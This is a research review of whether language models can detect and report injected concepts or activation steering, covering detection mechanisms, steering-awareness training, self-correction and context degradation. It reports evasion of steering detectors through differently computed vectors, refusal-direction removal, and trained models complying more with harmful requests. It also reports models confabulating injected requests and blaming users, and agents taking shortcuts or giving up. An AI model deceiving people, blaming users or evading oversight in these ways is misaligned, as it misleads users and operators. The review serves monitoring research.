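A model can also report an injected thought when nothing has been injected. Under a reworded prompt, Gemma did this for 93% of pictures of objects. The "thoughts" it reported were associations with the picture, such as "temptation" for an apple. Under the original wording, it had raised 3 false alarms in 972 trials.

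### How a disturbance becomes a report

Macar and colleagues traced the process inside Gemma3-27B after injecting concepts at layer 37 of 62. They used transcoders, which are separately trained approximations of the model's feed-forward steps. A transcoder splits a layer's computation into many small parts called *features*, each of which tends to respond to a particular kind of content.

They found two kinds of feature that affect whether the model reports an injection. *Gate* features, mostly in layers 45 to 61, push the model towards answering "no". They are most active without an injection, and their activity falls as an injection gets stronger, whether the experimenter adds or subtracts the vector. This fits Lindsey's finding that subtracted vectors were as noticeable as added ones. *Evidence carriers* sit earlier, mostly just after the injected layer. Each becomes more active when something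 pushes the activations in a direction specific to that feature. Some of those that respond to "granite" are about geology, while others respond to interjections in informal text. There are hundreds of thousands of evidence carriers, and removing a small group makes little difference. Together they suppress the gate features, which allows the model to answer "yes".

To test this, the researchers set the top gate features on injected trials back to their values from normal trials, and detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. Copying gate values from injected trials into normal ones produced false reports in up to 25.1% of trials. Removing the evidence carriers roughly doubled the activity of the main gate. Removing the features that pushed most strongly towards "yes" had no measurable effect. So Gemma's default answer is "no", and a report appears when enough small disturbances add up to switch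 that default off.

This default comes from training. The base version of Gemma, before any post-training, answered yes on 42.3% of normal trials and about 40% of injected ones, so its answers did not distinguish between them. OLMo-3.1-32B's developers have published copies of that model from each training stage. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate good answers, it gave many false alarms and could not tell the two kinds of trial apart. The ability first appeared after *direct preference optimisation*, which trains the model to favour the better of two answers.

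Macar and colleagues retrained the fine-tuned copy on 5,000 such pairs to find out what made the difference. Its detection rate rose to 14.4 percentage points above its false-alarm rate. When they trained it only on the better answer from each pair, its detection rate was 13.5 points below its false-alarm rate. The ability seems to come from comparing good and bad answers, not from the subject matter, because any single domain of the training data was enough and none was necessary. It is a modest by-product, since nobody trained these models to detect injections.

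Post-training also suppresses this ability. Chat models learn to refuse harmful requests, and much of this behaviour depends on a single direction in the activations. Macar and colleagues suspected that the same training teaches models to deny having thoughts. They removed the refusal direction from Gemma and injected concepts at strength 2, because the altered model became incoherent at higher strengths. Detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. The share of trials in which the model detected and named the concept rose from 4.6% to 24.1%. Four other models showed similar changes.

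That is a large gain, but a 7.3% false alarm rate would be a problem when faults are rare. If 1 session in 1,000 were faulty, then over 100,000 sessions the altered model would catch about 64 of 100 faults and raise about 7,300 false alarms, so under 1% of its reports would be right. When it reported nothing, the chance of a fault would fall from 0.10% to 0.04%. Few operators would want to deploy a model that has lost its ability to refuse. Permanently adding one trained vector may be a gentler method. It raised detection by 74.7 percentage points on concepts that hadn't appeared in its training, with no false alarms. The researchers trained the vector to produce this exact kind of report, so the result doesn't show that it would help with other faults.

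### Separate parts for "whether" and "where"

In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, researchers showed three models a prompt with ten labelled tokens and either injected a concept at one of the tokens or injected nothing. The model had to answer with a label or "none", and only the first token of its answer counted. This design avoids transcoders, which only approximate a model, and free-form answers, which need a judge.

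| Model | Finds the right position out of ten | Wrongly picks a position when nothing is injected |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54.5% | 10.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.3% | 37.2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66.0% | 12.2% |

Guessing a position at random would be correct 10% of the time. The reported accuracies are averages over six ways of labelling the tokens, and the results depended heavily on the labelling. With digits in shuffled order, for example, Llama wrongly picked a position on 87% of normal trials. The researchers also kept only the 300 concepts that each model had located best in earlier trials, so the models would locate an arbitrary concept less accurately. Random vectors of the same length produced results below chance.

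Each attention step consists of many parallel units called *heads*. In each model, the researchers identified 32 *gate heads* in the middle layers, 3 to 4% of the total, that affect whether the model reports anything. Replacing these heads' outputs on an injected trial with their outputs from a normal trial made the model answer "none" more often. The reverse replacement made it report positions that the researchers had not altered. One or two *router heads* in a later layer affect which position the model names. On injected trials, these heads attend more to the token just after the altered one. When the researchers redirected that attention to another candidate, the new position became the most common answer, though less reliably in Gemma.

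They then combined the two interventions, taking the gate heads' outputs from an injection at one position and the router heads' outputs from an injection at a second. The model usually reported the second position. When they returned the gate heads to their normal values, the model mostly stopped reporting positions, even though the router heads still carried the location. A model can therefore hold correct information about where a fault is and still answer "none".

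This seems to conflict with Macar and colleagues' findings that no single attention head mattered much and that removing a whole layer's attention had little effect. But the 32 gate heads are spread over several layers and were replaced together. If the heads can compensate for each other, removing one layer's attention at a time would not reveal their combined effect. The tasks and models also differed.

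### A "yes" that disappears before the answer

Information about an injection can be present in a model's late layers but not reach its output. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues tested for this with the *logit lens*, which converts the residual stream at an intermediate layer into word probabilities as if that layer were the last. They injected concepts into layers 21 to 42 of a 64-layer Qwen model. The probability of "yes" began to respond at about layer 48 and approached 100% around layers 58 to 62. It dropped sharply in the last two or three layers, and the model usually answered "no". Two larger models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, showed the same late drop.

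Lederman and Mahowald found this in even larger models. When Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B coherently denied an injection that had taken place, the odds of "yes" in their middle layers were often 10 to 1,000 times higher than on normal trials. On factual questions whose answer is no, injection lowered the odds of "yes", so it doesn't raise them for every question.

Operators may be able to recover the missing detections from inside the model, but vgel's *Small Models Can Introspect, Too*, an earlier blog post on the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, suggests a risk of false alarms. The rise towards "yes" seemed to have two stages. The earlier one appeared only when the injection was strong and the prompt explained how a model might notice it. The later one appeared in every condition and, more weakly, when nothing had been injected. Reading the signal at that later stage would therefore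 also pick up false alarms that the final layers normally remove. This suppression may remove some correct detections too, but it is probably part of why these models so rarely report injections that didn't happen.

### A general push towards "yes"

In one small model, Llama-3.1-8B, a bias towards "yes" explains all the apparent detections. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) injected concepts while the model processed a sentence and asked it whether it detected an injected thought there. They repeated the injection with other questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. For each question, they measured how much the injection changed the gap between the model's scores for "yes" and "no".

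With the strongest injection in the first layer, the gap between "yes" and "no" moved by 3.19 for the question about thoughts and by 3.22 for the control questions. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts had a correlation of 0.999. The researchers' adjusted measure counts any movement towards "yes" relative to normal trials, and by that measure the model seemed to detect injections with up to 97.3% accuracy, but all of this came from a general push towards "yes". The model normally favoured "no" by 3.96, so on average it still favoured "no" after the push. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports the same problem in the same model and notes that it may not arise in larger ones.

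The larger models' detections do seem to reflect more than a bias toward "yes", at least partly. Claude gave no extra "yes" answers to Lindsey's control questions, and Lederman and Mahowald's stricter controls explained some but not all of Qwen's detections. Macar and colleagues tested this more directly. If detection depended on a single direction that favours "yes", then for any two concepts A and B, injecting A minus B and injecting B minus A could not both trigger it, because they point in opposite directions. Yet both injections triggered a report in 23.3% of 1,000 pairs of concepts that Gemma usually detected.

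Even the small Llama can detect some injections. Hahami and colleagues showed it ten sentences, injected a concept over one of them, and asked which one. It chose correctly up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. It could also tell which of two sentences had the stronger injection, with up to 83% accuracy. An injection that only made the model more likely to answer "yes" wouldn't help it with either task. However, both abilities vanished when the researchers injected concepts after the first few layers.

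The model can thus fail the yes-or-no question but pass the multiple-choice one. The multiple-choice question may help an engineer who already knows that something is wrong to locate the fault. It can't be used to tell whether there is a fault, because a model that has to choose one of ten sentences will do so either way. When the model is allowed to answer "none", false alarms return, as the ten-position task shows.

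### Detecting something without knowing what

Lindsey required a model to name the injected concept, which makes it seem that the model perceives the injected thought and identifies its content. Lederman and Mahowald think that detecting the injection and naming the concept are separate events. In their view, the model detects only that something is odd, and if it then names the right concept, it does so because the injection is still pushing it to talk about that concept.

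Researchers tested Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B on 821 concepts. At the best layer, Qwen reported an injection in 53.9% of coherent answers, but it named the right concept in at most 13.9% at any layer. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple". This was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. If the models had partial access to the content, a wrong guess for "trumpets" should be something like "music". Instead, the guesses tended to be concrete, pleasant, common words, whatever concept had been injected.

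Three further experiments separate detecting an injection from naming the injected concept. In the first, the researchers put the injected word into the conversation beforehand, as the model's own acknowledgement of the instructions. This raised correct naming by up to 17.7 percentage points in Qwen, and detection by at most 11.4. In the second, they stopped injecting when the question ended. Detection hardly changed, but the model mentioned the concept much less, especially when the injection was in later layers. The third experiment examined timing. Wrong guesses came about 12 words into the answer, and right ones about 15 to 43 words in, depending on the layer. Detection was often clear from the first token.

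Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found evidence to the contrary. After the injection had ended, their Qwen model had to pick the injected concept from a numbered list of nine. When they read its answer at a late layer, it correctly picked "programming" 99.9% of the time, "death" 89% and "truth" 86%. It never picked "cats" or "bread". The model clearly retains information about the injected content. Lederman and Mahowald reply that this isn't enough, because an injection can make "death" more probable in everything that follows without the model recognising that anyone put it there.

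Research on the mechanism mostly supports the separation between detecting an injection and naming the injected concept. Gemma was best at detecting injections made in the middle layers and at naming concepts injected in late layers. Resetting the gates cut detection by three quarters. When the researchers made the model assume that there was an injected concept, the same reset reduced its rate of naming the concept only from 57.7% to 46.2%.

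### Tampering or an odd prompt

In Lindsey's experiment, the model's internal state is unusual only in trials where its activations have been tampered with. A model could therefore do well by reporting tampering whenever it detects an unusual state, whatever the cause. To address this, Singh and colleagues added a third type of trial, the "gaslight" condition, in which the prompt tells the model that it is obsessed with a concept and that everything it wants to say somehow relates to that concept, but the researchers leave its activations unaltered.

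When the models could answer only that there was or wasn't an injected thought, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B did well on the original kinds of trial, detecting a fair share of injections and raising very few false alarms. Both also classed gaslight trials as injections, which is not so unreasonable, since someone had planted a concept and the models had no other way to report it. The harder test added "textual manipulation" as a third answer. Llama then performed near chance and favoured the answer that someone had altered its activations, while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma also passed the two-way test and failed the three-way one.

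Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found something similar using a different method. In one set of prompts, they falsely told their model that someone had fine-tuned its weights towards a concept. The model did about as well as when they correctly described an injection. Whatever these models detect doesn't tell them what kind of interference they face.

Singh and colleagues conclude that the models are sensitive to irregularity in general, and that nothing so far shows them monitoring their own states. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* rejects this distinction, arguing that detecting an internal change counts as introspection if the report meets Lindsey's criteria, and that an anomaly detector can meet them. The gate heads support this argument because they influence whether the model reports anything, independently of what it reports.

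Both sides agree that these reports depend on internal states the text doesn't reveal, but Singh and colleagues also want evidence that the model represents those states *as* its own. They say that even passing the three-way test wouldn't provide this evidence, since a model could recognise the source of a disturbance by some simple signature. Based on the evidence from Gemma, the mechanism looks like a large collection of detectors for departures from normal, connected to a default answer of "no". Whether this counts as introspection depends mainly on the definition.

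### What an oddness signal is good for

An operator who only needs an alarm can ignore most of this dispute, since a report that names the wrong concept is still a reason to check the session. But an engineer diagnosing the problem has to know whether to restart a server, filter a document or block a user, and can't tell which from a signal that responds the same way to altered activations and to a strange prompt. The engineer needs an outside record, or can rerun the same text on a copy known to be healthy. If the odd behavior persists there, it probably comes from the text.

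Confusing odd prompts with altered activations also makes the alarm less reliable, because odd prompts are common. Users ask for role-play, paste in half a spreadsheet, or require every answer to mention a particular subject. The normal trials in Lindsey's experiment contained nothing like this, so their lack of false alarms is weak evidence about how often false alarms would occur in a busy chat service. The picture experiments suggest that ordinary content can both hide real injections and prompt false reports.

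It's also doubtful that results from concept injection carry over to accidental faults. Models notice concept vectors much better than random ones, and there is no reason to expect the effects of a rounding error or a faulty chip to resemble a concept vector. The noise experiments by Fornasiere and colleagues are more encouraging, but the model only had to choose between two sentences. Neither type of experiment shows that a model would report a mild disturbance spread over an entire conversation without being asked.

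Anyone who can inject a vector can also read the activations instead of relying on the model's answer. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found a far stronger signal before the final layers than in the answers. The operator of an open model could monitor that signal directly and choose the alarm threshold, which a yes-or-no answer doesn't allow. The company that trained a closed model could do the same, but its customers see only the text.

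## Whether noticing interference helps a model recover

A model that detects an injected concept can warn the operator, but the user still needs a correct answer. Detection might also help the model produce one, if it could discount the interference or restart its answer. The evidence so far is that models can learn to report interference without getting better at withstanding it.

### Training models to detect steering vectors

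Models that haven't been trained to detect injections miss most of them. In *Steering Awareness*, Rivera and Africa trained seven open models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, to report injections. They used *LoRA*, a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute. It leaves the original weights fixed and trains small matrices added to them. In half of the detection examples, they injected one of 500 concepts about two thirds of the way through the model, and the correct answer named the concept. In another quarter, the prompt suggested a different concept from the injected one. The rest had random noise or no injection, and the correct answer was that there was nothing to report. The researchers mixed in an equal number of ordinary instructions to preserve the models' general abilities. Training took about four hours per model on one graphics processor.

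They then tested the models on 121 new concepts. The best, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 7.9% of injections before training and 95.5% afterwards, when it also named the right concept in 71.2% of trials. Others learned less, and Llama 3 8B reached only 43.3%. None of the seven raised a false alarm, but the evaluation had only 125 clean trials, so the true rate could be as high as 2.4%. When the researchers varied where in the prompt they injected the concept, Gemma 2 9B raised false alarms on 4 to 6% of clean trials.

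The resulting detector is narrow. Gemma reported nothing wrong for 94% of random vectors, as it was trained to do, but it also missed many deliberate injections. There are several ways to compute a steering vector for a concept, and the researchers tried vectors from other methods, all scaled to the same length. They compared the directions of these vectors with those used in training by *cosine similarity*, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. Detection rates were at least 64% for methods with a similarity of about 0.7 or more, and at most 9% for methods at 0.3 or less.

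A standard result from signal detection shows why. Suppose that normal activations $h$ vary around an average $\mu$, and that $\Sigma$ records how much they vary in each direction. The best test for a known vector $v$ is to compute

$$s = v^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} (h - \mu)$$

and raise an alarm when $s$ passes a threshold. Injecting some other vector $u$ at strength $\alpha$ changes $s$ by $\alpha \, v^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} u$. If $u$ points in an unrelated direction, this stays small even when the injection is strong. If $u$ is the expected vector, it grows with the strength, which fits the sharp rise in Gemma's detection rate from 0% at strength 0.5 to 94% at strength 2.

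Singh and colleagues warn that fine-tuning of this kind may create a mechanism for one task rather than reveal a general ability. The transfer results support this concern. Someone who wanted to steer such a model undetected could compute the vector by a different method.

### Better detection, worse answers

The training damaged some models. Gemma's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, fell from 73.9% to 51.1%, and its score on school maths problems fell from 82.8% to 13.0%. The Qwen models lost less. Scaling Gemma's added matrices down to 70% raised its maths score to 66.5%, but its detection rate fell from 95% to 77%.

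To test whether detection helps a model resist interference, Rivera and Africa steered five of the models towards specific wrong answers to 150 factual questions. All five trained models gave those answers more often, by 4 to 25 percentage points, whereas they should have given them less often if noticing the injection helped. Gemma, one of the best detectors, had the largest increase, from 14.1% to 39.6%.

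Part of the increase comes from how the researchers counted. Strong steering makes untrained models incoherent, and a garbled reply doesn't count as the targeted wrong answer. At the highest strength, 55% of the untrained Qwen 2.5 32B's replies were incoherent. The trained models stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer, which is hardly better for users because they can at least see that garbled text is wrong.

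The trained Qwen 2.5 32B was also less safe without steering. It complied with 23% of harmful requests, compared with 1% before training. When the researchers steered it strongly towards compliance, it complied with 55%, compared with 19% for the untrained version.

They offer two explanations. One is that the report and the answer depend on different computations. In Gemma, they found that disturbances from different concepts gradually turned towards one shared direction in the layers after the injection, and this direction makes the model report an injection. Nothing then removes the disturbance from the activations that produce the answer. The other explanation is that the fine-tuning partly overwrote what the model uses to recall facts and refuse harmful requests, since it changed the same layers. This overwriting may have little to do with detection. Fine-tuning a model for equally long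 on something unrelated would show how much of the damage comes from fine-tuning alone.

The researchers suggest training models to report an injection and to answer correctly despite it. *Latent adversarial training* is an existing technique for the second goal. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) describes it as computing the disturbance, up to a set size, that most increases the model's error, then training the model to give the right output anyway. Nobody yet knows whether a model can learn this and still detect injections reliably.

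### Models that correct themselves under steering

Some models occasionally recover without being trained to. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026), McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues asked five models 38 everyday questions, such as how to organise a closet. At every token of the answer, they pushed the model's activations towards an unrelated subject. They took the directions from a *sparse autoencoder*, a separately trained network that splits activations into many features, and excluded features relevant to the question. They set the strength for each feature so that the model's first attempt would score about 30 out of 100.

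Claude Haiku 4.5 graded the answers. It counted a new attempt only where the model explicitly started again, with words like "wait, that's not right". A correction succeeded if the last attempt scored higher than the first. In one case, Llama-3.3-70B had to explain how to calculate probability while the steering pushed it towards body positions. It wrote about standing, sitting and lying, then said it had made a mistake and gave a better explanation, which raised its score from 0 to 75. The second attempt still contained a stray reference to Snell's law, from optics.

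Llama-3.3-70B corrected itself successfully in 3.8% of steered answers, and the four smaller models did so in fewer than 1%. The models also differ in design and training, so size may not explain the difference. No model restarted in any of the 7,892 answers without steering, so the restarts were a response to the steering or to the text it produced.

The count leaves out models that drift back to the subject without saying so. The researchers tried a second grading method that included gradual recoveries, but its scores were too high. A human gave an average of 3.3 to answers that the method had scored 8 or more out of 10, so the researchers didn't use it for their results.

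They also tried to make self-correction more and less common in Llama-3.3-70B:

| Condition, all with steering | Restarts | Restarts and improves | Share of restarts that improve |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 7.4% | 3.8% | 51% |
| Told to watch for drift | 31.7% | 14.8% | 47% |
| 26 selected features switched off | 5.5% | 2.8% | 51% |
| 26 random features switched off | 7.9% | 4.2% | 53% |

The instruction told the model to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off-topic. It made restarts four times as common but no more effective, so the share of answers with a failed restart rose from 3.6% to 16.9%. Other instructions told the model that something was distracting it, and some named the feature. On average across the five models, these helped less than the plain instruction to watch for drift.

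The researchers chose the 26 features by comparing activations when a question appeared with its own answer and when it appeared with another question's answer. Switching the features off prevented about a quarter of the successful corrections, while switching off random features that were similarly active prevented none. So the features contribute to self-correction, but most of it doesn't depend on them. The evidence that this holds for other questions is weak. On 20 new ones, the rate of successful correction fell from 5.0% to 3.8%, or from about 12 answers to about 9. About half of the features are no more active on off-topic text than on relevant text, so the features as a group don't simply detect drift.

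Fine-tuning had the same limitation as the instruction. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on invented answers that begin off-topic, admit it and start again. Training on more of these examples made the model restart more often under steering, but the share of restarts that improved the answer stayed flat. The model had learned to announce a restart, which is easier than answering well while being steered. Training with the steering switched on might work better, but the researchers didn't try it.

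### The same text without the interference

A restart could come from a signal in the activations or simply from reading off-topic text. To find out which, McKenzie and colleagues took the first 500 to 2,000 characters of steered, off-topic answers and put them into the turn of an unsteered copy of Llama-3.3-70B, as if it had written them. It restarted in 7 to 13.5% of cases, depending on the length of the text, and about 95% of its restarts improved the answer. On the same questions, the steered model restarted in 2 to 3% of cases and improved the answer about half the time. (This is below the 7.4% in the table because the test needed long off-topic passages, which excludes answers that the model corrected early.)

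The unsteered copy had no interference, so the text alone is enough to trigger a restart. A report of trouble from a steered model therefore doesn't show that the model monitored its own activations.

Multiplying the two rates gives a recovery rate of about 7 to 13% for the unsteered copy and 1 to 1.5% for the steered model. Steering made the model less likely to object to the off-topic text and spoiled many of the corrections it made. The comparison is imperfect because the steered model wrote its own text and the researchers kept only overall figures for it. Still, the large gap suggests giving a doubtful answer to a healthy copy of the model instead of asking the impaired one to try again.

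Even the healthy copy let at least 86% of the off-topic passages stand, a known weakness of unimpaired models. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) compares how often models correct an error in their own output with how often they correct the same error when it comes from someone else. The "blind spot", the failure to fix in their own text what they would fix in another's, is 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) reports that it averages 64.5% across fourteen open models and that adding the word "Wait" reduces it by 89.3%. A healthy copy may therefore catch more if it receives the passage as another author's work instead of its own earlier turn.

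It is harder to explain why the model sometimes stays on the subject after a restart, even though the steering is still on. The model may be continuing the text just before, which is now relevant. McKenzie and colleagues tested this with 447 answers that contained a successful correction. Steered text with nothing before it scored 8.7 out of 100 for relevance. When they put a clean, relevant passage of the same length as the corrected text in front, the steered continuation scored 30.4. The model's own text after a correction scored 54.5. Relevant preceding text therefore accounts for about half of the improvement. The rest might come from the model resisting the steering, but the correction's wording may also be a stronger reminder of the subject than a generic passage. Selecting only answers with successful corrections could also have contributed.

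### When the interference changes the question

In those experiments, the steering left the model's understanding of the question mostly intact, so it could compare its answer with what the user had asked. Interference can also change the model's representation of the request. Ou (2026), in *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests*, did this to six reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. One model was given a prompt asking for a haiku about a cellphone. It reasoned about quarks, wrote a haiku about a quark and, when told to quote its instructions, quoted a request for a haiku about a quark.

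Warnings restored the right subject in fewer than 5% of answers, even when the warnings named that subject. Some models attributed the conflict to a mistake by the user. Ou also tried to trigger a self-check in one model, but it did not restore the right subject in any of 24 attempts. The check compared the answer with the altered request, and the two matched.

This doesn't contradict the evidence that models can sometimes notice an injected concept. Ou points out that such a concept is separate from the input, so the model still has something intact to compare it with. Here the interference had altered what the model would check against. The models had 32 billion parameters or fewer and no training in introspection, so larger ones might do better. A saved copy of the user's request avoids the problem, as long as something other than the impaired model does the comparing.

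### Recovery without a report

Models also absorb small disturbances without restarting or mentioning them. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) turned the activations at an early layer of six models away from their normal direction and measured how far the activations near the end moved. Small turns had little effect, but the effect grew quickly past a certain angle. That angle was smaller for the direction of a single concept, such as gender or wealth, than for a mixture of two concepts. Models therefore seem to suppress meaningless disturbances more than meaningful ones, which may help explain why they rarely report random vectors.

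*Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues, 2026) proposes that later layers pull disturbed activations back towards the regions where activations from normal text lie. Artificial activations with roughly the same statistics as real ones behaved more like real ones with each layer they passed through. A larger disturbance can move activations into a normal region that is wrong for the input, which may leave later layers with nothing abnormal to correct. In Llama 3 8B, pushing the activations at one token into the region for refusals was enough to make the model refuse a harmless request.

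### Teaching small models to locate an injection

Yes-or-no tests mislead in small models such as Llama-3.1-8B, because of the general push towards "yes" described earlier. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, by Hahami, Sinha and Jain, therefore uses the two multiple-choice tasks instead: picking the injected sentence out of ten, and the more strongly injected one out of two. (An appendix to the paper treats the "yes" result as evidence of genuine detection, but the main text, which treats it as a bias, has the better reading.)

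The researchers then trained three Llama models to pick the right sentence. They injected concepts at randomly chosen layers and rewarded only the correct sentence number. Guessing would give 10% accuracy. Averaged over layers and strengths, the 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 9.6% to 60.6%, the 3-billion model's from 14.4% to 34.7%, and the 8-billion model's from 16.8% to 28.3%. Training on random noise instead of concepts raised the smallest model's accuracy only to 14.9%, and always injecting at the same layer raised it to 28.2%. General ability held up much better than in the steering-awareness models. With the most successful recipe, the smallest model's MMLU score fell from 49.1% to 46.7%.

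They argue that the ability carries over to judging strength, which they hadn't trained the models to do. The smallest model's average accuracy on that task rose from 30.2% to 52.2%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. At the best layer and strength, its accuracy rose from 49.9% to 100%, so some ability carried over under favourable conditions.

Every training example contained an injection, and the prompt began the model's answer with a statement that it had detected one. The model therefore never learned when to say that nothing was wrong, which matters for monitoring. This work is evidence about locating a disturbance but not about recovering from it, because nobody tested whether the model could answer questions better while under interference.

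### What to measure

*Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, 2026) shows that two models can recover from interference equally often even if one remarks on it far more than the other. Cetoli replaced every "the" in a model's answer with an unrelated word, such as "scarf", while the model was still writing. Phi-4 remarked on the odd word in only 1% of its answers and Qwen2.5-14B in 46%, but both gave the correct answer 48% of the time, the highest rate among the 19 models.

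A test therefore needs separate figures for the following:

| What to measure | On impaired trials | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Share in which the model reports a fault | Reports on normal trials |
| Attempted correction | Share in which the model restarts or revises its answer | Restarts and revisions on normal trials |
| Successful correction | Share in which an attempt leads to a correct answer | A healthy copy continuing the same text |
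| Side effects of training | Change in how easily the interference produces wrong answers | The model before training, including its ordinary scores and refusals |

The tester should also count correct answers in which the model attempted no correction, or silent recoveries will look like failures. "Successful" should mean that the final answer is good enough to use, so an answer that only improves from 0 to 20 out of 100 would not count.

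Attempted and successful correction are related:

$$\text{successful corrections} = \text{attempts} \times \text{share of attempts that succeed}$$

An instruction or some fine-tuning can raise the first factor without changing the second, as happened with both Llama models. The extra attempts then lead to more failures, and on normal trials they could spoil answers that were already right. Theron's maths experiments showed the same risk: a low confidence figure made models discard correct steps. The instruction to watch for drift therefore needs testing on normal trials before anyone adds it to a deployed system.

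## Decline over long contexts and lost instructions

A model can get worse during a session without anyone interfering with it. Performance can fall as text accumulates, long before the context window is full. When the window fills, the software running the model usually replaces the history with a summary, which may leave out an instruction. Both problems lie in the text the model reads, so whether it can notice them depends largely on what that text still contains.

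### Why performance falls as text accumulates

The attention step divides a fixed total of weight among the earlier positions, so an old instruction shares that weight with everything written after it. Liu and colleagues found in *Lost in the Middle* (2024) that models also underuse information in the middle of a long input. The general decline in performance as inputs grow longer is called *context rot*, also the title of a 2025 report by Hong and colleagues. The division of attention weight can't be the whole cause, though. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, cites work by Du and colleagues in which length alone hurt performance, even when the extra tokens were blank or hidden from the attention step.

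Serval's own experiment scored several abilities separately. A small model, Qwen3-8B, kept a ledger of records for 400 steps. Each record had a short code and two numbers. The model had to write how many records it had processed so far, then either copy the code and add the numbers or, if the code had appeared before, mark the record as a duplicate. After step 200, the error rate for spotting duplicates rose from 0.19% to 1.1% per step, counting each run only up to its first such error. The running count was never wrong in 8,000 steps. The longest run used only about 60% of the model's context window.

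Repeats that came 5 or 40 steps after the original were no harder to detect late in the run than early, but the model missed more of those that came 150 or 300 steps after. It also marked new codes as repeats more often, once in 3,860 chances before step 200 and 39 times in 3,740 afterwards. Serval considers these false alarms compatible with interference, in which older items that resemble the current one disrupt recall. An outdated version of a fact can disrupt recall of the current version in the same way. The experiment can't separate the effect of interference from that of length.

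A falling success rate doesn't prove that a model is deteriorating. If it makes an error on 0.2% of steps throughout, the chance of getting through 400 steps without one is

$$0.998^{400} \approx 45\%$$

To show decline, a tester has to show that the error rate per step goes up, as Serval did.

The error rate can rise partly because a model's own mistakes become part of its input. Sinha and colleagues found in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that errors in the history make further errors more likely whatever the model's size, and that letting the model reason before it answers removes the effect. When Serval added 10 to the count in one of the model's earlier lines, the model continued from the wrong number without correcting it in all 20 runs. When a short line stating the true count came before each later message, all 20 runs returned to the right number within two steps.

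Not every reminder helps. Adding a block of irrelevant prose before each step made the count go wrong in all 20 runs, and so did adding a list of the codes seen so far, even though that list was useful for spotting duplicates. Repeating the full rules before every step led to errors on duplicates within 25 steps in every run. These results come from one small model that answered without reasoning first, but they are a reason to test reminders before adding them to a deployed system.

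Models can also stray from their goals and rules as text accumulates. Arike and colleagues (2025) reported that agents drift from their goal when other objectives compete with it. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, measured how well models followed rules over 25 turns. A Mistral model's compliance with one prohibition fell from 73% at turn 5 to 20% at turn 25, while it followed three positive instructions at least 93% of the time. Qwen 3.5 397B's compliance with the same prohibition fell from 60% to 10%. Not every result fit the contrast in the title. The models kept following most of the other prohibitions, and Qwen followed one of the positive instructions less than half the time.

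### Awareness of length

A model might notice that its context is long without noticing that the length has degraded its performance. For example, it could know that it has used 150,000 tokens but not that it has stopped following a rule.

Models are poor at judging the length of a prompt unaided. *Context Language Models* (2026) describes a simple check in which three models estimated the number of tokens in prompts of different lengths. On longer prompts, they tended to repeat the same few figures, such as 6,200 or 9,800. GPT-5.4 came closest, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 tended to guess too low. Including token counts in the prompt helped, especially when they appeared close to the point where the model had to answer.

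A wrong estimate of the remaining context can change a model's behaviour. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left, gave very precise wrong figures, and took shortcuts as it approached the supposed limit. Cognition worked around this by switching on a window of 1 million tokens but using only 200,000. With so much apparent room, the model behaved normally. The error in *Context Language Models* runs the other way, because a model that underestimates the tokens it has used will overestimate how many remain. The models and settings differ, so an operator can't assume that the bias always goes one way.

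In *Lost in Context*, Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026) studied this behaviour, which they call *context anxiety*. They gave six models the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, up to 4,095 in the hardest version. All the puzzles fitted within the models' limits, but some models still gave up, writing that the solution would be too long. Giving up accounted for 73% of Claude Sonnet 3.7's failures but only 11% of Sonnet 4.5's. When Sonnet 4.5 failed, it had usually tried the puzzle and got the answer wrong.

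Models overestimated their token use by about 24% in attempts that expressed this worry and underestimated it by 19% in the others. The researchers infer that overestimating makes models give up. However, they asked for the estimate after the model had finished, so a model that had just called the task too long may have given a high figure to match. Fine-tuning on correct solutions without such remarks cut the behaviour by more than half, which suggests that much of it is habit.

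The software around a model can count tokens exactly and put the figure in the prompt, so in practice nobody needs the model's own estimate of length. Degradation is harder to measure from outside, which would make a model's own report of it more useful.

### Agents that carry on with a failing task

People who use coding agents report that after long sessions the agents redo finished work and return to approaches they had already rejected. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a search agent that spent its whole budget on an unproductive monologue and never answered. An agent in this state would ideally report that it was stuck.

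In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked five models for this kind of report. They let each model work without a limit and saved the run. Then they replayed the run up to each turn, told the model how much it had used, and asked it either to estimate how much more it would need or to say that the task couldn't be finished within the budget. Because they asked on a replay, the question couldn't change how the task went. The tasks included solving a box-pushing puzzle, searching the web, repairing software and running a simulated warehouse.

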